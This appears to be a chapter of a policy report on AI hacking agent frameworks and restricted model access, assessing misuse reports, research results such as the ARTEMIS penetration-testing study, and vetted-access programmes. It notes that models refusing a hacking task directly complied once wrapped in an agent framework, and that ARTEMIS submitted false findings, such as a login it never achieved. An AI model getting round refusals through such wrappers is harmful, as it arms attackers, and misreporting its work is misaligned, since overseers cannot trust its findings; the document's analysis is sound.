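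## HexStrike AI and the quality of the first misuse reports

Under British law, a hacking tool's author is in a weaker legal position after learning of real attacks, but it can be hard to tell from the news whether any have happened. In early September 2025, news sites reported that criminals were using HexStrike AI, a free agent framework by the security researcher Muhammad Osama, to break into Citrix network equipment. The reports were based on the security company Check Point's account of posts on criminal forums.

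### What HexStrike AI does

HexStrike AI is an MCP server that connects general models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security tools. If a tool fails, the server retries it automatically.

Osama told iTnews (*Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*) that the framework was more than a wrapper around existing tools, because it analyses a target and adapts its strategy. He accepted a comparison with Metasploit, but described his project as "giving life to hacking tools". iTnews installed version 6.0, connected it to Claude and had it gather information about websites with common tools. This confirmed that the connection worked, but breaking into a network appliance is much harder, and iTnews noted that nobody had yet tested the framework independently.

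### What Check Point saw

On 26 August 2025 Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, its equipment for managing network traffic and remote access. The worst, CVE-2025-7775, let an attacker run code without logging in. Attackers had been exploiting it before the disclosure, according to SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025). Check Point also acknowledged existing attacks on this flaw and said nobody had confirmed any on the other two.

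Over the next 12 hours, Check Point's researchers watched forum users discuss using HexStrike AI to find and attack NetScaler equipment. The report mixes what the researchers saw with what the posters said and what the company concluded.

| Kind of statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Observed | Forum discussions, a Russian post claiming success, lists of apparently vulnerable equipment for sale, and the framework's source code |
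| Claimed by posters | HexStrike AI had found the equipment and exploited the flaws, and it cut the work from days to under 10 minutes |
| Inferred by Check Point | The skill barrier "seems to have collapsed", attacks would increase within days, and criminals were already using the framework against the flaws |

None of the observations records an attack with HexStrike AI. Check Point named no victim, published no logs and did not report checking any of the posters' claims. People who sell access to other people's equipment also have a reason to exaggerate.

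An ordinary scanner could have produced the lists of equipment without any AI, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, was counting the same equipment. It found 28,000 systems vulnerable to CVE-2025-7775 in the week of the disclosure and nearly 8,000 on 2 September, according to a news item that the OpenText Cybersecurity Community (2025) reposted.

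Check Point's summary also says that attackers were planting webshells (small programs that give remote control of a hacked server). It says this in the same sentence as the forum talk, so a reader could easily take the webshells for HexStrike AI's work. Further down, Check Point cites them only as evidence that attackers were exploiting CVE-2025-7775 and doesn't link them to HexStrike AI.

The reported timing is also confused. Check Point wrote that criminals began discussing how to use the framework against the Citrix flaws "within hours" of its release. But SC Media dates version 6.0 to about two weeks before its article, or roughly 20 August, several days before Citrix disclosed the flaws. The discussion more likely began within hours of the disclosure. That is still quick, but it is only evidence that criminals were interested in the framework, not that they were using it.

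### The 10-minute figure

Check Point's report contains two versions of this figure. In the summary, criminals claim to have reduced exploitation time from days to under 10 minutes. Later, Amit Weigman, who wrote the report, says a task that might take a person days or weeks "can now be initiated" in that time. Starting quickly is not much of an achievement, since the task may still take days to finish or fail.

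It is also unclear whether the posters already had exploit code when the 10 minutes began. Writing a NetScaler exploit from scratch in that time would have been remarkable in 2025, but running someone else's exploit code can take only minutes, even without AI. Check Point didn't report which model the posters had connected, although the result would depend heavily on it.

### How the claim hardened

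Check Point dropped some of its caution within days. In its bulletin for the first week of September, Check Point Research (2025) described the framework as "reducing exploitation time from days to minutes", without attributing the claim to criminals. It was more careful about the attacks, saying only that attackers "quickly tried to repurpose" the tool.

Journalists then made small changes in the same direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* changed a task that could be "initiated" in under 10 minutes to one that could be "accomplished" in that time. SC Media opened by stating that cybercriminals had used HexStrike AI to exploit the Citrix flaws, but the details it gave were of forum users discussing the idea. The Hacker News (2025) kept the qualifications in its article, which said that criminals were "attempting" to use the tool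 and that they "claim" to have succeeded, but its headline said they were weaponising it.

Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, also picked up the story, publishing *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* on 5 September 2025. Despite its headline, the article cites discussions on the dark web.

The strongest version is in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025) classes the episode as an "AI incident", meaning that harm has happened, and refers to "real-world security breaches" and installed backdoors. The text is labelled as AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns against treating it as the OECD's official view.

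The entry lists nine news articles, all from 3 and 4 September, but not all of them are independent. Two have the same headline, and iTnews, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine all took the story from Check Point. The Register's headline, "Crims boast of using HexStrike AI against Citrix bugs", is a fair summary of the evidence. The database nevertheless cites that article to support its conclusion that the tool's use "directly led to harm". Cyber Security News made a much stronger claim than The Register, that hackers were exploiting the flaws "Within 10 Minutes".

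The exaggeration probably did little harm to anyone running NetScaler equipment. Attackers were already exploiting the worst flaw, so the advice to patch immediately was right whether or not HexStrike AI worked. The exaggeration matters more for decisions about release, because a count of misuse based on reports like this one would include intrusions that may never have happened.

### Osama's response and the later evidence

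Osama did not answer SC Media's questions. He told iTnews that he had built the framework to give defenders, red teams and researchers the speed that attackers were beginning to gain. He expected attackers to use such tools to attack sooner after a flaw became public, and argued that defenders could use them to detect attacks and patch faster. A LinkedIn post in the project's name made much the same case. Neither response, as the two outlets reported them, disputed the forum posts or gave an example of a defender who had benefited.

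The project stayed public. In January 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *hexstrike-ai* listed 1,390 forks and a last code change on 6 November 2025. With that many copies, withdrawing the project would no longer have removed the code from circulation, though many of them have probably never been run.

Better evidence of misuse came some months later. Assured (2026) describes an attacker who was using HexStrike AI in December 2025 and replaced it within eight weeks with a custom system called ARXON. ARXON sent data from victims' internal networks to models including DeepSeek and Claude, which returned step-by-step attack plans. The attacker also used AI to generate code.

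The case confirms that a real attacker adopted HexStrike AI, and it is also evidence of how easily attackers could replace the framework. If one attacker could build a substitute in at most eight weeks, withholding HexStrike AI might have delayed that attacker by a couple of months. The delay might have been longer, because using HexStrike AI may have taught the attacker what to build. Less capable criminals might not have been able to build a substitute at all.

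In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that a suspected China-linked group had deployed HexStrike AI against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group combined it with a memory system that recorded the targets' exposed systems, so the agent could choose its next tool based on what it had already found. The group also used Strix, another agent framework, to find and verify flaws. The report described reconnaissance and a search for flaws with little human oversight, but did not say that the group got into either network.

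In November 2026 CISA named HexStrike AI among the frameworks it had seen attackers use, but did not say how many of its incidents involved each one. Check Point was therefore right that criminals would adopt HexStrike AI. But none of these later reports concerns the Citrix flaws or supports the 10-minute figure.

### Villager's download count

*Cyberspike Villager*, a September 2025 report by the AI security company Straiker, describes a second framework, Villager. It was made by Cyberspike, a group based in China, and connects DeepSeek's models to the hacking tools in Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for testers. Cyberspike had posted it on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and it had about 10,000 downloads in two months. Straiker saw a "realistic risk" that attackers would adopt Villager as they had adopted Cobalt Strike, though it less cautiously subtitled the report "The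 AI-Native Successor to Cobalt Strike".

PyPI's download count doesn't measure how many people used a package. One person who installs the package on five machines can add five to the total, and so can an automated system that rebuilds the same project five times. Services that mirror the index or scan it for malware also download packages that nobody there intends to run. Some of the remaining downloads were surely by people who wanted to try the tool, but there is no way to tell from the count which were by students or testers and which were by criminals.

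The published download figures for Villager don't fit together well either. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports 10,030 downloads since the release on 23 July, at an average of just over 200 every three days, but that rate would produce only about 4,000 in two months. Downloads may have surged at some point, perhaps because automated services fetched a new version, or the average may describe a quieter period. In either case, the total is a poor guide to how many people were using Villager regularly.

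Some coverage treated Villager's download count as evidence of crime. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* attributed all 10,000 downloads to hackers in its headline and reported that hackers were already deploying the tool. TechRadar's *A mysterious Chinese AI pentesting tool has appeared online* more carefully reported that threat actors were "most likely" among the people downloading it. That is a reasonable guess about any free hacking tool, regardless of how many times it has been downloaded.

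A better reason to be suspicious of Villager was an earlier product from its developer, Cyberspike. According to Red Hot Cyber, researchers found that this product contained the remote access tool AsyncRAT and plugins for tools such as Mimikatz, and concluded that Cyberspike was repackaging known malware as testing kits. This casts doubt on the developer's purpose, which would matter to a German court, but doesn't establish that anyone had attacked a victim with Villager. CISA did not name Villager in November 2026. Its list gave only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that Villager had not become Cobalt Strike's successor, though it would be odd to leave out a tool that had.

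### A scale of evidence for misuse

Reports of misuse can be ranked by how directly they connect a tool to a break-in. Download counts rank below all of these reports, because they count copies of a tool without showing how people used them.

Some of the best public evidence comes from attackers who leave their servers exposed. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) examined one such server, whose owner had scanned millions of targets for a flaw called React2Shell. The logs confirmed more than 900 successful exploits and recorded how the automated system ranked its results and collected passwords and other secrets. The attacker had used two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, to support and coordinate the work.

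| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum talk | Criminals are interested, and some say they have used the tool | Whether anyone has | HexStrike AI in September 2025 |
| The tool in an attacker's hands, or aimed at a known target | A real attacker used it | Whether it got the attacker in | HexStrike AI in Google Threat Intelligence Group's report |
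| Responders' confirmation without published details | Attackers used such tools in real incidents | How many incidents involved each tool | CISA's statement of November 2026, which also covers ARTEX |
| Forensic findings, such as logs from the attacker's or victim's machines | Which attacks succeeded, and by what method | How many would have succeeded without the tool | The DFIR Report's 900 exploits |

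A higher place on the scale means it is more certain that misuse happened, but not that the tool helped more. Claude Code and OpenClaw are general-purpose agents, so this attacker would still have had them even if every hacking framework had been kept private.

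## ARTEMIS and other research agents as evidence of defender gains

Attackers who misuse an agent framework sometimes leave logs, but a prevented break-in leaves no record. Most evidence of what defenders gain from these frameworks therefore comes from research, where people can at least count the flaws an agent finds and how many are then fixed. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) describes one of the most realistic tests. AI agents and ten human professionals searched the live computer science network of a large research university for flaws. The researchers also published ARTEMIS, the agent framework they had built for the test.

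### The test on a university network

The network had about 8,000 machines. Each tester got an ordinary student account and a virtual machine with the same hacking tools. The researchers asked the professionals to work at least ten hours and paid each $2,000. ARTEMIS ran for sixteen hours, but only the first ten counted.

In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other agents, and up to eight of them ran at once during the test. A separate module checks their findings before submitting them. The researchers tested two versions, one running entirely on GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also tested five existing agent frameworks, one of them with two different models.

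Each valid finding had a severity score W, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw, along with scores for how hard the flaw was to detect (D) and to exploit (E). A tester who exploited the flaw earned W + D + E points, while one who only confirmed that it existed earned W + D − 0.2E.

| Tester | Valid findings | Total score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | About $60 (average US pay) |
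| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | No figure |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 | About $60 (average US pay) |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | No figure |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | No figure |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | None | 0 | No figure |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but that ranking depends on the scoring formula. One professional found 13 valid flaws, which were more severe in total than ARTEMIS's nine, but finished two places lower because those flaws were easier to find and exploit. Clients usually want to hear about easily exploited flaws first, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding difficulty departs from normal practice.

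The formula also has no penalty for false reports. Only 2 of the ten professionals' 71 submissions were false, compared with 7 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the website had sent it back to the login page.

ARTEMIS works through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote console in the browser. ARTEMIS reported minor misconfigurations of the same console and moved on. But working in text also helped it exploit an old server that none of the professionals got into. Their browsers would not load the server's page because its encryption was outdated.

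The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. This suggests it was worse at recognising promising leads than at exploiting them. All the models in the test are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at both.

### What the university gained

Before the researchers published their results, the university fixed every flaw the study identified. The professionals alone had found 49 different flaws, and each had found at least one that gave administrator-level access. The university already scanned its network every month and set deadlines for repairs, so the test exposed problems that routine scanning had left open.

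That was a real gain, but the professionals would have produced most of it without any AI. The old server is the clearest case of a repair the university owes to ARTEMIS. It is unknown whether any of the repairs prevented an intrusion. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so a real attacker may have found some of the flaws harder to exploit.

Lin and colleagues emphasise cost, comparing $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. However, the $18 version finished seventh and nearly half of its reports were false, while the version that finished second cost about as much as a professional.

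These figures cover only the fees for using the models. During the test, a researcher watched each agent's session and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. A company that paid a supervisor $30 an hour would spend $48 an hour on the cheaper version, plus the cost of sorting real findings from false ones. Agents could still save money if one person can safely supervise many of them, but the study didn't test that.

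### Four reasons for an open release

Lin and colleagues gave four reasons for publishing ARTEMIS, largely following the reasoning of Cybench:

- Offensive agents are dual-use, so testers can use them as well as attackers.
- The added risk is minimal, because others have released similar tools and new ones are easy to build.
- Regulators need evidence to make informed decisions.
- Other researchers need to be able to reproduce the work.

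They also argued that human testing is too expensive to do continuously, and that many organisations can't get access to closed autonomous tools.

Dual use alone does not justify releasing a tool, because tools that do more harm than good can also be dual-use. Testers have long made the dual-use argument for Metasploit and Mimikatz. But the study measures the defensive side, which most such arguments do not.

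The study gives regulators useful evidence, but most of it is in the paper, so they do not need to download the agent to learn that it outperformed nine professionals. Publishing the code lets a sceptical government test the agent independently, though the researchers could instead have given the code to a few public institutes.

Reproducibility is a better reason for releasing code, but other researchers can't check ARTEMIS's nine valid findings with the code alone, because they can't test the same network and the university has since repaired the flaws. For now, they can inspect how ARTEMIS works and try it elsewhere. Lin and colleagues plan to build replicas of such networks so that others can repeat the evaluation.

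The claim of minimal added risk fits badly with the study's own results. Lin and colleagues say that attackers could already get similar tools, but they also found that ARTEMIS "significantly outperforms" existing frameworks. GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, but the same models did not refuse it when run in ARTEMIS. Shahriar and colleagues report that many hacking agents likewise get their offensive power from the framework rather than the model, which often refuses the same task when a user asks directly.

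This difference did not appear on Cybench, a standard benchmark of self-contained puzzles. GPT-5 succeeded 48.6% of the time in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. Anyone who measured added risk only on Cybench would have concluded that ARTEMIS added none.

Some evidence also supports the claim. HexStrike AI was already free to download, and ARTEMIS may have offered criminals little beyond it. Lin and colleagues didn't test HexStrike AI. The attacker quickly replaced HexStrike AI with ARXON, which suggests that a capable person can build such a tool.

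Events in 2026 made agent frameworks as a group look more dangerous. gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, summarises an FBI notice that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in ten sectors, including healthcare and energy. Cisco Talos warns in *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) that these frameworks reduce the skill attackers need and speed up intrusions.

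Those warnings concern other frameworks, and they don't establish that publishing ARTEMIS caused any attack. Withdrawing ARTEMIS today would probably deprive criminals of very little, because they now have plenty of alternatives. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, found several people distributing ARTEX after its author took it down. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent forks of CyberStrikeAI also remained available.

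But the risk from ARTEMIS is small today partly because other developers have also released frameworks. Lin and colleagues had reason to think that their release alone would change little, but no evidence that many such releases would do little harm combined.

### Systems that find and repair flaws

An agent could favour defenders more if it also fixed the flaws it found. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that search open-source software for flaws and write patches without human help. The rules required the finalists to publish their systems, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its entry.

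DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 flaws organisers had planted in real software (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. The systems in the final submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and the average cost per task was about $152.

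The systems also found 18 real flaws, which are stronger evidence of defender gains than the planted ones, and produced patches for 11 of them. According to CyberScoop, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and the teams patched none of the real flaws in C.

The scoring gave developers a reason to work on defence, because a patch earned up to six points and an input that proved a flaw existed earned at most two. Attackers have little use for patches, but they could run only the part of these systems that generates such inputs. Crashing a program is still some way from breaking into a network, though it gives an attacker a useful start. Adding repair to a system that finds flaws therefore helps defenders without doing much to hinder attackers.

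A patch can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*. They ran two simpler agents on the same flaws and had experts check the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38% of the patches from Claude Code and 46% of those from the other agent. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did or introduced a new bug. Two of the most accurate competition systems still got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Someone who understands the software therefore has to review each patch, which takes up some of the time the system saves.

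Publishing the systems did not immediately make them useful to defenders. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were still "largely unusable" outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that the organisers had since shut down. They built a framework that runs such systems on an ordinary user's own machines and moved the winning system, Atlantis, onto it. Atlantis then found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in 8 open-source projects. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* says the winning team is now working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to get such systems into practical use.

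The same difficulty probably kept attackers from using these systems. Litvak found in 2020 that attackers rarely adopted tools that were hard to use, and a system that depends on a defunct cloud setup is very hard to use. Making these systems easier to run will help both sides, though maintainers have an advantage because they can patch their own software directly. Everyone else has to wait for the update and install it, which many organisations are slow to do.

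Agents that only find flaws can add to maintainers' workload. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MOBILECYBENCH* that agents now report flaws faster than maintainers can review them. They note that submissions to bounty platforms, which pay people for reporting flaws, have more than doubled since early 2026, and that some programmes have paused payments. They also found 23 new flaws in Android apps, of which maintainers had confirmed 12 and patched 7 by publication. With such a backlog, a correct patch helps a maintainer more than another report.

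### What research groups hold back

MobileCybench, the benchmark that produced those 23 flaws, was only partly released. Its developers published the software for testing agents on 13 apps but withheld anything that would give an attacker a working exploit. *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) instead builds a limit on targets into its agent framework, which runs on free or local models. TermiAgent turns public exploit code into modules that an agent can run, and its developers set conditions on who may have it.

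| Project | Limit | What an outsider could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | People supervised every session during the study | Run the code without supervision |
| MobileCybench | No agents' exploits or run logs, and no details of unfixed flaws until the fixes are out | Run agents on the same apps and find some of the flaws again |
| PentestChain | Scans only targets on an allowed list, with the project files behind a review link until full release | Change the list or delete the check |
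| TermiAgent | Code and exploits only for researchers who apply, prove their qualifications and sign a responsible-use agreement | Build a substitute or obtain a leaked copy |

PentestChain's target list is on by default, and the operator sets it when starting the program. It is a sensible protection against mistakes and against someone who hijacks the AI application that controls the tool. But the program cannot check whether a listed target's owner agreed to the test, so a criminal operator could list a victim. Patel and Almaiah are therefore wrong to say that the list makes authorised testing "an enforced precondition". The review link may not restrict much either, since the paper includes it and any reader can follow it.

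The people who supervised ARTEMIS could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. They saw no unsafe or out-of-scope activity during the study. That is reassuring about careful use, but people who download ARTEMIS may run it without this supervision.

Withholding material is more robust than adding a check to published code, because outsiders can remove the check. MobileCybench's limits also suit the danger, since a specific exploit does less harm once users have installed the fix. The developers can then publish more with less benefit to attackers. However, the developers found many of these flaws with ordinary coding agents, so withholding the exploits gives maintainers some time but can't stop other people from looking for the flaws.

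TermiAgent's developers have no single fix to wait for before releasing its code. Their conditions for sharing it resemble Cobalt Strike's vetted sales and have the same weakness, since an approved researcher could leak a copy. The conditions also make it harder for others to check the results, although the developers published the 510 test machines they used. TermiAgent works with small open-weight models, so if its code leaked, no model provider could cut off the people using it.

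### Whether small organisations benefit

In theory, small organisations have the most to gain from cheap testing. Patel and Almaiah designed PentestChain for them, and it cost nothing in model fees across ten runs. But every run was against the researchers' own machines, and four of the five targets were old or deliberately vulnerable. On the only modern target, PentestChain found no working exploit and mostly reported lesser problems, such as missing security settings on web pages. Such a report might still help a small company, but no company used one in the study.

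ARTEMIS doesn't fill this gap. Its test took place at a large university whose staff could monitor the agents, recognise false reports and repair the real flaws. A clinic without a security specialist might be unable to do any of this, even if the software were free. The AI Cyber Challenge systems are for people who maintain software and can change its source code, which few small organisations do.

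None of these studies shows a small organisation using an agent to test its own network. Such organisations are more likely to benefit indirectly. When an agent helps a maintainer fix a flaw in a widely used program, a clinic can get the repair through an ordinary software update, as with the Windows protections that followed Mimikatz. This requires only that maintainers can run the agents and that users install the updates, so not every organisation needs its own hacking agent.

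## Claude Mythos Preview and restricting the model instead of the framework

ARTEMIS ran on models that its developers had neither trained nor controlled. An agent framework achieves little with a weak model, so a model's developer can limit misuse even when the framework is free to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic tried this by giving only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it considered too good at hacking for general release.

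### What the developer of a hosted model can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a hosted model can monitor use, revoke access and improve safeguards after release. Monitoring also provides evidence of how attackers use the models. Happe and colleagues reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, and found that attackers mostly used the models to gather information, write and debug malware, and compose phishing messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. The reports cover only the misuse that the companies noticed, but the developer of an open-weight model can't compile even a partial record like this, because it doesn't see what people do with their copies.

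When a company catches an attacker, it can close their account. The attacker may then open another or steal one, so a ban works best when accounts are hard to get.

### From restricted access to general release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach the same level soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model on their own code and on open-source projects. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

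On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) it wrote that general release would need safeguards to prevent misuse, and that no developer that it knew of had built them yet. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards send some cybersecurity and biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately cautious and that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. Participants in the restricted programme could upgrade to Mythos 5.

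Anthropic seems to have settled for less than it had asked for on 2 June. After the launch, it described safeguards that made misuse harder and monitoring to catch the misuse that got through, and it conceded that perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any provider. It also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working for the company. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the government was worried about Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that other public models could already do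 what had caused the concern. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned around the start of July, after the government relaxed the controls.

Nobody could have recalled the pirated copies of Cobalt Strike like this. The order was also an export control, and American export controls don't apply to hacking tools that anyone can download. But the episode hurt defenders. A security team that had come to rely on Mythos 5 lost it overnight because of a dispute about Fable 5.

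### What Glasswing participants found and fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged the rate of false reports to be lower than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

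Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. For this scan, it gave figures for each stage, which show the gap between finding a flaw and fixing it.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or by Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, according to the check | 1,587 |
| Real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
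| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic gave three reasons: many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. He was right about the open-source patches at the time, though Mozilla's 271 fixes are a substantial exception. Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is normal practice, but it means outsiders can't check the total of 10,000.

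Over roughly the same period, companies used Claude Security, a product running the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, which is much quicker than waiting for a volunteer to fix it. This count isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which covers only severe flaws in other people's software. Still, a shortage of people to write and check patches held back repairs in open-source projects more than lack of access to Mythos Preview did.

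### How far ahead the model was

Restricting a model achieves little if attackers can do the same things with another one. Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reached different conclusions about Mythos's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

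To measure skill at exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI attributed some commentators' earlier claims that the two models were equal partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

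The evidence on discovery was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of published high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Glasswing, but Glasswing also brought a great deal of money, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as much. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

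Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity, which save people time. Schneier's scepticism about discovery therefore has some support, but it doesn't extend to exploitation.

This makes the restriction look better targeted than chance alone might have made it. Without access, defenders could still find many flaws using a public model, but attackers lacked the ability in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead, writing working exploits. Defenders lost something too, because a working exploit is also the best proof that a reported flaw is real.

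### Getting approved

OpenAI took a similar approach. It started a programme for vetted users in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Approved defenders got a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, while the public got the ordinary one.

The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access and has two tiers. OpenAI offers the lower tier, Blue, to individuals and organisations for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. The higher tier, Red, is only for organisations doing advanced security assessments. Only Red reduces refusals by the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval.

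Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three access tiers that replaced the company's previous arrangements in October 2026. Defense Access covers analysis and repair. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

The tiers for offensive work have much in common with Fortra's vetted sales of Cobalt Strike.

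| | Cobalt Strike | Anthropic's Red Team Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Buyers who pass vetting and export checks | Organisations, with up to 75 users each | Approved organisations |
| What the vendor considers | The buyer's identity and purpose | Proof of testing work, such as an accreditation, and the applicant's own security | Identity, intended use, risk, and ability to strengthen security more widely |
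| Government use | The licence forbids military, police and intelligence use | Government red teams can apply | Governments can apply to Daybreak |
| What the customer receives | A copy of the program | Use of models on a provider's servers | Use of models on a provider's servers |

Anthropic requires applicants for Red Team Access to confirm that they run background checks, use phishing-resistant logins, and restrict the work to devices the organisation controls. An in-house red team must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These conditions cover what happens after the sale, the stage at which Fortra's vetting failed.

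The last row shows the larger difference, which is that both AI companies can cut off a customer who turns out to be a criminal. That advantage would disappear if somebody stole the model's weights, which would then circulate much as cracked copies of Cobalt Strike did.

### Large firms and independent researchers

Vetting gives AI companies influence over who succeeds in the security industry. Axios called them "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Three of the original partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so for a time they had a tool that many of their competitors could not buy.

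Independent researchers have a more lasting complaint because neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers. A freelance tester can do the same work as an employee of a large firm and still not qualify.

The companies reply that they are widening access as fast as is safe. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people, so fixing their software also protects people who never use the model. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools eventually. Individuals can get Defense Access with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. A small testing firm without accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs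 two certified testers and can document recent work. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers.

OpenAI likewise said its programme was meant to include nonprofits, maintainers and researchers, SecurityBrief UK reported. In an open letter in August, both companies and more than 100 others asked AI developers to provide responsible access, funding and training. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, notes that the letter emphasised critical infrastructure organisations with small budgets.

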